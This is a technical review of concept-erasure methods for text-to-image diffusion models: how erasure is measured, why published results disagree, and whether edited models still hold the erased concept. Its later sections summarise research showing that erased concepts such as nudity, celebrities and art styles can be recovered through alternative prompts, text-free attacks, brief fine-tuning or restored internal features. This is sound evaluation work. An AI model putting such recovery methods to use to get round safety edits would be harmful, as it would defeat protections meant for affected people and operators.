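In this test on SDXL, SPEED lowered Van Gogh's CLIP score by 0.3, compared with 2.5 in Li and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts. A list of 1,734 styles leaves SPEED no exact null space at Stable Diffusion 1.4's width of 768, but at least 314 free directions at SDXL's width of 2,048. If room to edit were the main limit, SPEED should have erased more on SDXL.

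Novello and Tonello attribute this limit to the size of the key and value matrices, which have 19 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SDXL. They argue that a concept's information is spread thinly across so many parameters. But the wider text embedding contributes only a factor of 2.7 to this 18-fold increase. The rest comes from the image network, which has 70 cross-attention layers instead of 16, and a larger share of them are wide.

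The number of parameters is also an unconvincing explanation for UCE's weakness. UCE solves the same least-squares problem for every row of every matrix, and how closely it can move a target to its anchor depends on the embeddings and the penalty weights, so adding rows doesn't make the fit worse. The pooled vector and traces of the target in other tokens seem more likely causes, since neither depends on how well UCE fits the target's own vector.

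Novello and Tonello's remedy, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight to UCE's objective. The penalty sets 80% to 90% of the key and value weights to zero, which they describe as confining the concept to a lower-dimensional subspace. However, a matrix of mostly zeros can still have full rank, as a large identity matrix does.

SPACE had the strongest effect on Van Gogh, but it lowered Picasso's score more than Van Gogh's, by 6.2 points compared with 3.8. In this test it seems to have weakened painters' styles in general. It was more selective when the researchers erased Van Gogh and Monet together, and CLIP still recognised Picasso in 92% of images.

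Two generators with the same token width provide the clearest evidence that width isn't decisive. Zhou and colleagues counted nudity detections in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. The table shows the detections remaining after each edit as a percentage of the unedited model's.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (768) | Stable Diffusion 3 (4,096) | FLUX (4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 14 | 37 | 35 |
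| SAFREE | 14 | 23 | 36 |
| AdaVD | 23 | 21 | 63 |
| Uni-AdaVD | 6 | 17 | 32 |

AdaVD worked about equally well at widths of 768 and 4,096, but left three times as much nudity in FLUX as in Stable Diffusion 3. One likely reason is the type of encoder. AdaVD takes its target from one token's vector, which suits CLIP better than T5. Stable Diffusion 3 still receives token vectors from two CLIP encoders, while FLUX receives them only from T5. Uni-AdaVD, which adapts the target vector to T5, left half as much nudity in FLUX as AdaVD did, though it differs from AdaVD in other ways.

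None of these comparisons changes only the width, so the limits on free directions have been derived mathematically but not tested directly. Researchers could test them in SDXL by confining an edit to 768 randomly chosen dimensions of its embedding space and comparing it with an unrestricted edit of the same rank. With 1,000 independent retained vectors, the restricted edit would have no free directions and the unrestricted one would have 1,048. The encoders, the pooled vector and the image network would be the same in both.

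## How is erasure measured, and how far can the numbers be compared?

Published results for the same method and the same painter can differ widely. When Zhang and colleagues used UCE to erase Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images that CLIP labelled as his fell from 63% to 7%. Das Biswas and colleagues used GPT-4o, which detected his style in 95% of images both before and after the edit. Chen and colleagues measured similarity to his real paintings, which fell from 0.89 to 0.60. Li and colleagues measured how well the images matched prompts that name him, and the score fell only from 28.75 to 28.10. The studies used different prompts and probably different UCE settings, but they also measured different things.

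### Classifier accuracy

The most direct measure is the share of the edited model's images in which a classifier still detects the target. Chen and colleagues used it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. After erasing one class from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they generated 200 images from the class name and classified them with CLIP. They generated another 200 from three synonyms, such as "jet", "aircraft" and "plane" for "airplane", to check whether the edit had only blocked the name. They also used images of the other nine classes to measure how much damage the edit had done. The table gives the percentage recognised, averaged over all ten erasures, and a summary score.

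| Method | Target | Synonyms | Other classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.63 | 83.64 | 98.63 | 3.7 |
| SAFER | 8.20 | 7.99 | 91.14 | 91.6 |
| MACE | 8.49 | 10.53 | 97.35 | 92.7 |
| UCE | 13.54 | 23.18 | 98.45 | 86.4 |
| ESD | 18.27 | 16.26 | 86.76 | 84.0 |

Chen and colleagues write that UCE slightly degrades the other classes, but in their table UCE leaves those classes almost intact, while SAFER loses 7.5 points on them. Erasing cats with SAFER reduced recognition of the other classes to 86.4%.

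The summary score is the harmonic mean, which is low if any component is low. Li and colleagues use it for celebrity erasure. In their largest test, UCE erased every target but left only 20.9% of the people it was meant to keep recognisable. The ordinary average of those two rates would be about 60, while the harmonic mean is 34.6.

The CIFAR-10 test has three successes to combine: the target is missing from images made with its name, it is missing from images made with synonyms, and the other classes are still there. For SAFER these are 91.80%, 92.01% and 91.14%, so the harmonic mean is

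3 / (1/0.9180 + 1/0.9201 + 1/0.9114) = 0.916

The same calculation gives 0.927 for MACE. SAFER erases more but ranks lower because it does more damage to other classes. The formula counts erasure twice, once for names and once for synonyms. Without synonyms, MACE's lead would grow from 1.0 to 2.9 points. A developer who considers failing to erase a target much worse than damaging other classes could reasonably weight the components differently and choose SAFER.

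Results for synonyms should be compared with the unedited model's results for the same synonyms. By that measure, SAFER erased synonyms slightly less well than names, leaving 9.6% of the original CLIP detections for synonyms and 8.3% for names. The raw detection rates after erasure are in the opposite order, 7.99% for synonyms and 8.20% for names, because CLIP recognised only 83.64% of the unedited model's synonym images.

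Classifier accuracy doesn't distinguish a good replacement from a ruined picture. If an edit turned every airplane into noise, the classifier would detect no airplanes and the erasure would get a perfect score.

Celebrity tests have the same weakness, since a picture without a usable face counts as a success. Li and colleagues use the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which covers 2,300 famous faces. It can't test the erasure of private people, who may also want their faces removed.

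For styles, the result depends on which labels CLIP can choose from. Zhang and colleagues used a separate list for each artist. Van Gogh's contained five artists' names as well as "Starry Night scene", "sunflower painting" and "generic modern art". If only his name counts as recognition, a picture that CLIP labels "Starry Night scene" counts as erased even if it looks like his work. This may be why CLIP recognised him in only 63% of the unedited model's images, the lowest figure for the five artists.

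Chen and colleagues measure style similarity by comparing each image with the closest real painting, which requires no labels. However, the closest match tends to get closer as the set of paintings grows, so scores from different reference sets aren't comparable. The measure also lacks a baseline score for complete erasure, which one could estimate by comparing other artists' pictures with Van Gogh's paintings.

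### CLIP score and over-erasure

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and its prompt, usually multiplied by 100. A lower score on prompts for the erased concept means stronger erasure, while a higher score on everyday captions means the model's images still match what the user asks for.

Li and colleagues argue that very low scores on target prompts typically indicate over-erasure, meaning that the edit has damaged concepts other than the target. This is plausible. Given the prompt "Snoopy on a beach", the edited model should still produce the beach, and some kind of dog if "dog" is the anchor. An image that has lost the beach and the dog as well as Snoopy scores lower than one that has lost only Snoopy.

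Their own results for erasing Snoopy give the argument limited support. The damage column shows the average FID between the edited and unedited models' pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu and Hello Kitty. The table includes RECE, which builds on UCE by repeatedly searching for new embeddings of the target and erasing those too.

| Method | Snoopy: CLIP score | Other characters: FID |
|---|---|---|
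| Unedited | 28.51 | – |
| Kumari and colleagues | 25.44 | 34.7 |
| SPEED | 23.50 | 21.7 |
| UCE | 23.19 | 25.4 |
| MACE | 20.90 | 87.5 |
| RECE | 18.38 | 28.8 |

MACE has a low score and did by far the most damage, which fits the argument. But RECE has the lowest score of all and did less damage than the method of Kumari and colleagues, which erased the least. A low score on target prompts is therefore a reason to check the generated images and the other concepts, but it isn't evidence of damage by itself.

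A better test would also score the unedited model's pictures of a dog against the Snoopy prompts, as a baseline. If the edited model's pictures for those prompts score about the same, the edit has replaced Snoopy with a dog. If they score much lower, it has probably removed something else as well.

Low CLIP scores are more informative when they measure general ability. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports both erasure and general ability for SAeUron, a method that suppresses selected internal features of the image network. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAeUron raised the erasure rate from 14% to 100%, but the average CLIP score fell from 25.75 to 14.07. STEREO reached 96.3% with a score of 24.74. SAeUron's score is close to the 13.49 that UCE got on everyday captions after its celebrity edit had ruined the model's images,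 so SAeUron's perfect erasure rate is probably due largely to images that no longer show much of anything. The erasure rate starts above zero, at 14% here and 31% on Stable Diffusion 3, because even an unedited model doesn't always produce a recognisable target.

### FID on everyday captions

FID compares two sets of images through the features that an image-recognition network computes from them. It treats each set of features as a bell-shaped cloud with an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and calculates

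FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If an edit moves the average from 5 to 6 and the standard deviation from 2 to 3, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

The captions usually come from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, but researchers use two different reference sets to calculate FID. Moon and colleagues compared generated images with real ones, and even their unedited model had an FID of 13.2. Li and colleagues compared images from before and after the edit, so the unedited model would score zero by definition. The same FID therefore means something different in each paper. FID also tends to be higher when it comes from fewer images, and Li and colleagues used 1,000 captions while Moon and colleagues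 used 30,000.

FID doesn't measure whether each image fits its caption. Shuffling the images among the captions would leave it unchanged, which is one reason to report the CLIP score as well. An average over everyday scenes can also hide the loss of one neighbouring concept. When MACE erased Snoopy, for instance, it also damaged SpongeBob. This damage is much clearer in the FID for pictures of SpongeBob, which was 102.8, than in the FID on everyday captions, which was 42.6.

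If the edited and unedited models start from the same noise, their outputs can be compared image by image. Zhang and colleagues did this for retained classes on FLUX, using LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's features, and PSNR and SSIM, which compare pixels and local structure. The average LPIPS was 0.058 with Double Projections and 0.118 with UCE (lower is better). UCE did better on only one of the ten classes, tench. These measures catch small changes, but they also penalize harmless ones, such as a dog facing the other way. Zhang and colleagues apply them only to retained concepts, since an erased concept is supposed to look different.

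### Counting nudity

To measure nudity erasure, most papers use I2P, the benchmark of 4,703 inappropriate prompts, and NudeNet, a detector that marks body parts in an image. Many of the prompts never mention nudity, so the benchmark tests more than whether a word is blocked. Li and colleagues counted a body part when NudeNet's confidence was at least 0.6. The second column below leaves out armpits, bellies, feet, buttocks and male chests.

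| Method | All body parts | Female breasts and all genitals | Everyday captions: CLIP score | Everyday captions: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 576 | 270 | 26.53 | – |
| RECE | 80 | 16 | 25.98 | 40.37 |
| SPEED | 113 | 36 | 26.29 | 37.82 |
| MACE | 119 | 45 | 24.06 | 52.78 |
| UCE | 139 | 46 | 26.24 | 38.60 |
| Kumari and colleagues | 157 | 73 | 26.14 | 39.26 |

RECE erased the most and SPEED changed everyday images the least, so the choice between them depends on which matters more to the developer. MACE did worse than SPEED on every measure in the table. RECE left fewer than half as many detections of the most explicit kind as SPEED did, and its FID was only 2.6 points worse. Li and colleagues say that RECE sacrifices preservation, but they don't report how much FID varies between runs.

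The total number of detections can be misleading. Armpits, bellies and feet make up 47% of the unedited model's detections and 66% of RECE's. An image of someone in a swimsuit can add several detections, while an explicit image may add only one.

Chen and colleagues restricted the test to I2P prompts with a nudity level above 70. They report 376 detections for the unedited model, although their figures for individual body parts add up to 385. They report 22 detections for SAFER and 29 for MACE. SAFER's lead means very little, because bellies account for five of the seven detections and the two methods tie on female breasts and female genitals.

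Dividing by the unedited model's count doesn't make the two studies comparable. In Li and colleagues' test, MACE left 21% of the detections and UCE left 24%, so the two methods look similar. In Chen and colleagues' test, MACE left 8% and UCE left 38%, nearly five times as many.

### Why the same method gets different results

Some differences come from the scoring rule. An image classifier ranks the possible labels for an image, and researchers can look for the correct label only in first place (Top-1) or anywhere in the first five (Top-5). Zhang and colleagues use Top-1 and call it stricter than the Top-5 accuracy of earlier work. It is stricter for retained classes, where the correct label has to come first, but more lenient for the erased class. If the top three labels for an image are "palace", "monastery" and "church", in that order, the church counts as erased under Top-1 but not under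 Top-5.

They also merge classes that look alike, such as "cassette player" and "tape player". Without merging, an edit could count as a success just because the classifier labels the resulting picture "tape player". Merging also raises the unedited model's accuracy, so results with and without it aren't directly comparable.

Similar names can refer to opposite measures. Kim and Qi define the "erasure success rate" as the share of images in which a classifier still finds the target, so a lower rate is better. Other papers use similar names for the share in which the target is gone.

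The number of images matters more than a reader would guess from most tables. Li and colleagues generated 800 images per cartoon character, using 80 prompt templates and 20 denoising steps. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) used 10 prompts per concept and 50 steps. Zhang and colleagues report a spread for the methods that involve training, but not for UCE and Double Projections, because these always produce the same edit. Their results still vary, however, because the edited model starts every image from random noise. If each class had 100 test images, as the whole-number percentages suggest, a model that showed the target in none of them could still produce it in up to 3% of images.

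Results for single classes can reverse between closely related models. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier still recognised churches in 4% of images after ESD and in 25% after ConceptPrune, a method that removes selected neurons. On version 1.5, the figures were 25% for ESD and zero for ConceptPrune. After UCE, the classifier still recognised cassette players in 12% of images on version 1.4 and 41% on version 1.5. Averages over all ten classes were more stable, going from 7.2% to 7.4% for ESD, from 7.8% to 10.5% for UCE and from 0.8% to 0.7% for Double Projections. Results for only one or two targets are therefore weak evidence about a method. Most of the evidence also comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version on which researchers tuned many of the methods.

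### What broader benchmarks add

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) surveys how earlier papers tested their erasure methods. Most covered only 7 to 20 concepts, named the target in the prompt and checked for damage to unrelated concepts. EMMA covers 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 styles, 30 company logos and 7 kinds of inappropriate content. Some of its prompts describe the target without naming it, for example by describing a dog as a loyal companion with a wagging tail. It also compares damage to random concepts with damage to concepts similar to the target.

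The researchers tested five methods, with 30 images per prompt. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased object.

| Prompt | Unedited | MACE | UCE | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3 | 1.4 | 17.4 | 10.3 |
| Synonym or nickname | 59.1 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| Short description | 70.7 | 23.6 | 22.0 | 32.4 |
| Long description | 76.8 | 29.5 | 26.2 | 38.3 |

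MACE ranks far ahead of UCE on prompts that use names, but slightly behind it on prompts that use descriptions. With long descriptions, MACE still produces 38% as many detections as the unedited model. For inappropriate content the figure is 88%, so MACE had little effect on those prompts.

Prompts that describe a concept without naming it are especially hard for low-rank methods. A direction learned from the word "dog" can miss a sentence about a wagging tail, just as one learned from "Van Gogh" can miss "Starry Night". Deleting directions for tails and walks would block the sentence, but would also affect prompts about cats and hikers. Researchers therefore need to judge a method's result on descriptions together with its result on similar concepts. MACE kept 91.6% of random objects and 79.4% of similar ones, compared with about 94% of both for the unedited model.

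Several of EMMA's other results need careful interpretation. The unedited model already fails to produce the right celebrity from a description in more than 90% of images, so high scores on that test don't measure erasure. After MACE, recognition was 36.9% for random logos and 34.7% for similar ones. The gap was larger in the unedited model, at 43.5% and 39.2%, so it doesn't by itself show the extra damage to similar concepts that Wei and colleagues report.

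EMMA also reports that erasure preserves or improves image quality. For celebrity prompts, FID fell from 130 to 84 after ESD. But FID was measured against photographs of everyday scenes, so an edit that replaces celebrity portraits with something more ordinary lowers FID without making the images better.

The benchmark's timings are also hard to explain. Images took 2.5 seconds with the unedited model and between 5 and 20 seconds after UCE, depending on what it had erased. UCE only replaces matrices with others of the same size, so it shouldn't slow the model down. The software or the load on the machine probably differed between tests.

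EMMA is unusual in measuring social bias. It tests whether pictures generated from a neutral prompt such as "a person" resemble pictures of men more than pictures of women, and it makes similar comparisons for ethnicity. With ESD, the gender score rose from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, while the ethnicity scores stayed the same or fell. Wei and colleagues conclude that ESD amplifies both kinds of bias, but their table supports this only for gender.

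A second benchmark, SEE, tests combinations of words. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) combines the same 79 objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials. A prompt can also leave out the size, colour or material, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. The benchmark covers six methods and uses CLIP and three models that answer questions about images to check what each picture shows.

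The four checkers gave similar results. After MACE, for example, they detected the erased concepts in 26% to 29% of images. The choice of checker can't explain large disagreements in a test like this one, although it may matter more for styles, which are harder to define than a red car.

SEE found much more damage than EMMA did, even though both benchmarks used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same objects. After erasure with MACE, CLIP recognised retained concepts in only 55% of SEE's images, compared with 92% for the unedited model. One likely reason is that SEE also erases phrases such as "blue couch", which can affect other blue things. In one example, every method that erased "blue couch" also left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

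SEE also showed that when a prompt included an erased object with some attribute and a retained object, the attribute often moved to the retained one. With "bench" erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The unedited model made such mistakes in 35% of images and the edited models in 52% to 61%. The usual measures miss this effect because a classifier that checks only for a bird would count the wooden one as preserved.

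Whether other results count as failures depends on what erasure should mean. After the researchers erased a broad category such as "vehicle", prompts for its members still worked. In seven of the eleven categories, CLIP detected a member in more than 80% of images with every method. SEE counts this as failure, and it would be a failure in a safety filter. But the methods were given only the word "vehicle", and someone who wants to erase the word's general meaning may still want the model to generate cars.

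Wei and colleagues concluded from EMMA's results that current methods remove concepts only superficially. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a concept's absence from test images doesn't establish its removal from the model, so good results would support the opposite conclusion less strongly.

### What a test of a low-rank method should report

EMMA covers five methods, none of which projects a concept subspace out of the prompt's embedding. The papers that propose projection methods each use their own tests, and a few additions would make their results much easier to interpret.

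Comparing results requires knowing the rank, the rule used to choose it, and any cutoffs that vary by layer. Results at several ranks would show whether the chosen one is a sensible compromise or the only one that works. Deleting the same number of random directions would be a useful control, because if that also weakened the target, part of the effect would come from general disturbance. Results at several edit strengths would also help. In the celebrity tests, UCE erased all the targets in one study and fewer than half in another, so a curve of erasure against damage is more informative than a single point.

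A rank is hard to interpret without details of the text encoder, so a paper should give the encoder's name and width, the layer that supplies the vectors, and how the method treats the start marker, padding and pooled vector. It should also test a generator with a different type of encoder, such as T5.

Besides the number of concepts in the retain set, papers should report the number of phrasings per concept and the singular values of the resulting table, which show how much freedom the edit had. They should also score concepts inside and outside the retain set separately, and include the target's closest neighbours among those outside it. Otherwise, a method that protects only the concepts in its retain set can look much more precise than it is.

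Paraphrases used to test erasure should include synonyms, titles of works and descriptions, but not prompts that were used to find the directions. Each kind of paraphrase also needs a score on the unedited model, because a prompt that never produced the concept would otherwise count as a successful erasure. The sample has to be large enough to support the reported failure rate. Estimating a rate near 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 images, which is more than many papers generate for a single concept.

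## Does the model still hold the concept after the edit?

A projection on the text side changes what the image network receives but leaves its visual knowledge in place. SAFREE and HiRM don't alter the image network, and merging a projection into the weights changes only the network's key and value matrices. These edits block one way of generating the concept, but others may still work.

Removing the knowledge itself would be harder. *TEA* (2026) cites a finding that semantic attributes are located in a few components of the text encoder but are spread across much of the image network.

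*VisualErase* (2026) compares edits to different sets of weights, using the same training objective each time to erase Van Gogh's style. The researchers then attacked each edited model with one method that works through the prompt and another, TINA+, from a line of work that leaves the prompt empty. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Weights trained | Parameters (millions) | Attack through the prompt | Attack without text |
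|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values in cross-attention | 19.2 | 2 | 46 |
| All of cross-attention | 44.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-attention | 49.6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both kinds of attention | 93.5 | 0 | 0 |

Training only the key and value matrices in cross-attention stopped nearly every attack through the prompt, but the attack that didn't go through the prompt still recovered the style almost half the time. This is likely because an empty prompt produces the same 77 keys and values for every image, so changing those two matrices only swaps one fixed set for another. The queries, the output matrices and self-attention, which this training leaves unchanged, all work on image features. The result covers one style, and the method trains the weights instead of computing a projection, but it changes the same matrices that a merged projection would.

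### What linear erasure guarantees

The theory of erasing a concept from vectors comes mainly from work on language models. *LEACE* (2023) considers vectors with labels, such as "mentions the concept" and "doesn't". A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the total. The paper proves that if both groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier can do better than making the same prediction for every vector, and that if the averages differ, some linear classifier can.

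The theorem covers convex losses, which classifiers usually minimize in training. One half of the proof uses the fact that, for these losses, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average vector. If both groups have the same average vector, the classifier can therefore do no better than give every vector the same score.

To erase a concept linearly, an edit therefore has to remove δ, the difference between the two averages. A projection I − UUᵀ does this if and only if δ lies in the span of U. SHIFT estimates δ directly by averaging the differences between prompts with and without the concept. SVD on target prompts alone has no comparison group, so the span of the directions it finds needn't include δ. In a generator, δ can differ between token positions, so one projection for the whole prompt may need many directions.

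Many edits remove δ. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least on average:

e' = e − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(e − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two equally large groups have the averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and within each group both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to zero, turning (3, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE sets it to the value that the second coordinate predicts, 0.8 × 2, and gives (1.6, 2). The average squared change is 1.36 instead of 2.

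LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept, however many dimensions the embedding has. In a test with 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 dimensions from a language model's vectors, while an older method removed 360 and still didn't hide the labels completely.

LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy. Suppose nine in ten vectors with the concept have the value 1 along some direction and the tenth has −9, while vectors without the concept have −1 and 9 in the same proportions. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would change nothing. Yet guessing from the sign alone is right 90% of the time, and a random vector with the concept scores higher than one without it in 81% of pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about rankings.

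An image network is also nonlinear, so it may still distinguish two groups whose averages match, as in the earlier example. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear model from detecting the concept without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data are generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in a form as hard to find as an encrypted message.

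Information that a classifier can find in the edited vectors won't necessarily affect the image. Researchers train the classifier to detect traces of the concept, but the image network's weights are fixed, so it uses a trace only if it already responds to it. But the theory describes only the vectors for particular prompts. Even if an edit removed every trace of Van Gogh from those vectors, the network would keep its ability to generate images in his style.

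### Hiding a concept from nonlinear readers

Saillenfest and Lemberger match the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. If x and x' are vectors with the concept and y and y' are vectors without it, their method, LEOPARD, looks for the projection that minimizes

D² = avg k(x, x') + avg k(y, y') − 2 avg k(x, y)

The function k is 1 when two vectors are identical and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. The method uses a bell-shaped k, for which D is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

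One test used biographies encoded by BERT, a language model whose vectors have 768 dimensions, as in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before the edit, a small neural network could identify the person's gender 99.4% of the time. Keeping only 150 dimensions reduced this to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, but accuracy at predicting the person's occupation also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. The edit removed 618 dimensions, whereas linear erasure would have removed one, so it is no longer low-rank in any useful sense.

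In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) move each vector separately. They train a small neural network to detect the concept and compute which change to a vector would weaken the detection. They keep only the part of that change that lies along directions in which similar, unedited vectors vary, and limit the size of the step. They repeat this many times, retraining the detector every eight rounds to find what remains of the concept.

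The strongest version of MANCE first applies LEACE and a projection that makes the groups' spreads more alike. The researchers tested it on 39 combinations of a language model and a concept, allowing accuracy on another concept that should stay to fall by at most three points. After LEACE alone, a new neural network still detected the target concept with accuracy 18.6 points above guessing. This version of MANCE reduced that margin to 0.0 on the 37 combinations where it stayed within the limit. Without the restriction to natural directions, it stayed within the limit on only 30 combinations, where the margin was 9.8 points. These results come from one kind of detector, and a better one might find more.

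None of these three papers tests its method inside an image generator. MANCE comes closest, with tests on CLIP's embeddings of photographs, but Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text vectors. Testing MANCE in Stable Diffusion would be worthwhile, because keeping edited vectors close to natural ones might avoid the poor images that unusual embeddings can cause. It would take more computation than a projection, though, because MANCE changes each vector differently and a developer couldn't merge it into the key and value matrices.

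### Three tests of two edited models

Researchers have recovered erased concepts with inputs other than the concept's name. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between avoidance, where an edit steers the model away from a concept it still holds, and removal, where the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept at all. They tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three styles. They searched for other inputs that would recover each concept, and they also had each edited model finish images after the unedited model had run the first five of 50 denoising steps.

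Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, briefly retrained edited models on ten objects, either by reversing the erasure training objective or by using a few pictures of the target. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, asked whether a concept can return by accident. They erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities.

All three studies cover the closed-form method UCE and the fine-tuning method ESD. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the target, before and after each test. The first two rows use the version of ESD that changes weights outside cross-attention.

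| Test | UCE: before | UCE: after | ESD: before | ESD: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other inputs | 4.4 | 71.2 | 1.0 | 31.8 |
| Images begun by the unedited model | 4.4 | 42.7 | 1.0 | 32.5 |
| Reversed erasure training | 11.2 | 48.8 | 0.5 | 76.7 |
| Training on pictures of the target | 11.2 | 58.3 | 0.5 | 47.0 |
| Training on other celebrities | 0.1 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 95.0 |

**Closed-form edits.** UCE was the easiest to get around with other inputs, as expected, because it only redirects certain words. RECE, which builds on UCE, did only somewhat better, at 58.2%.

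The retraining results for UCE vary a lot between objects. Training on pictures raised recognition of chainsaws from 0% to 98.5%. UCE had largely failed to erase golf balls, leaving recognition at 68.5%, and training on pictures lowered it to 15%. In their text, Liu and Zhang give an average of 59.0% for reversed training, but the figures in their table average 48.8%.

UCE held up best when the training pictures were unrelated to the target. Fine-tuning on photographs of other people probably does little to undo the link between an erased name and its anchor. But the model may still hold the concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, models edited with UCE or one of several other methods sometimes produced an erased object for a prompt that asked for something else, such as a car for a prompt about an airplane.

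ESD, which erases concepts by fine-tuning, provides the strongest evidence here that a model still held a concept that seemed erased. Recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 14.4% to 95.0% after training on new pictures that showed none of them, and a model can't learn one person's face from photographs of others. For MACE, which also involves training, recognition rose from 4.2% to 39.1%.

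The other tests give the model some information about the target, so their results are harder to interpret. A model can learn to draw chainsaws from pictures of them, even if it has never seen one before. If the unedited model starts the image, the target's outline may already be there. Running the same tests on a model trained without the target would distinguish what the edited model retained from what the test supplied, but none of these studies did this.

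Results also vary among fine-tuning methods. When Lu and colleagues tested a version of ESD that trains only the cross-attention layers, other inputs recovered the erased concept in 65.9% of images, nearly as often as with UCE. Where the model is edited seems to matter at least as much as whether the method involves training.

More aggressive training made the target much harder to recover. Other inputs brought it back in 6.3% of images with STEREO, and in 0.6% with a method that simply trains the model to do badly on the target. But these two models produced recognisable images of unrelated concepts only 52% to 53% of the time, compared with 75% for UCE. STEREO's erasure also looked less thorough when the unedited model ran the first ten steps instead of the first five, with recognition of the target rising from 3.2% to 21.2%.

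This drawback may be avoidable. When *VisualErase* added a term to protect other concepts, its FID improved from 22.0 to 14.7 and neither attack recovered Van Gogh's style. Both results come from one style, and a new kind of attack might still succeed.

### Restoring a few internal features

Shi and colleagues examined the edited models with sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each concept, they chose 30 features that responded less to it after the edit. During generation, they added back the original model's response for these features, leaving the weights and the prompt unchanged, and compared the results with those from doing the same with random features.

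The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough successfully erased images to test. A concept counted as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and the scores passed a statistical test. Concepts were recovered in 40 combinations, made up of 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity and 14 of the 39 for styles, characters and logos.

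All 13 concepts were testable for UCE and both versions of ESD, so their results can be compared directly. The audit recovered nine concepts after UCE, eight after ESD in cross-attention and five after ESD outside cross-attention. It recovered four of six after SPEED, which is a closed-form method like UCE.

The total of 40 is generous because the researchers counted a success under either of two rules for choosing layers, which recovered 22 and 37 combinations, and because they reused test scenes while developing the method. When they fixed everything in advance and tested whether cats could be recovered after UCE on new scenes, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features and 21 for the unedited model. In a separate sample, human raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 images, compared with 2 of 20 for random features.

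A failed recovery doesn't show that a concept is gone either. After UCE, the 30 features restored Van Gogh's style in only 15% of images, but adding the full average difference between the original model's responses with and without the style restored his brushwork in 65%.

The added features also carry information of their own. When the researchers used an earlier set of cat features with prompts about dogs, a detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 2 of 40 without the features. The features can therefore produce a cat that the prompt doesn't mention. But they are the same at every location and every step, so they can't contain the cat's layout, which presumably comes from the network's weights.

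Evidence on projection in newer generators is limited. In FLUX, the researchers erased English springer spaniels with Double Projections. Intervening with springer features then produced a detectable springer in 11 of 48 images, compared with 8 for random features and 6 with no intervention. Such small differences are weak evidence of how much of the concept the model still holds.

### Is blocking access enough?

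For a hosted service, suppressing a concept may be enough even if the model still holds it, because users can't reach the model files. The operator can also filter prompts and images, and repair a failed edit for everyone at once. The main concern is then how the model responds to prompts that users can send, including descriptions that don't name the target. In EMMA's tests, such descriptions often still produced the target after MACE. The argument is weaker for services that let customers fine-tune the model or upload unfinished pictures.

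The protection is weaker still for openly released weights, because anyone who has the files can retrain them. Liu and Zhang timed the recovery of one object, and every run finished in under seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The celebrity test shows that recovery can also be accidental, so someone who fine-tunes a model on their own pictures could bring back an erased person without noticing. UCE's stability in that test is an advantage against such accidents, but it offers little protection against someone who wants the concept back.

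Blocking access may also not satisfy a person who asks a developer to remove their face, because they may object to the model storing their likeness even if no prompt produces it. Suriyakumar and colleagues mention the European "right to be forgotten" as one reason for research on removing training data, but a person may have this objection whatever the law requires of image generators.

Complete removal is hard to define. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove related styles such as Edvard Munch's. A model that can draw beagles and simple cartoons might get close to Snoopy from a careful description, even if it had never been trained on images of him. Preventing that would mean removing abilities the edit is supposed to preserve.
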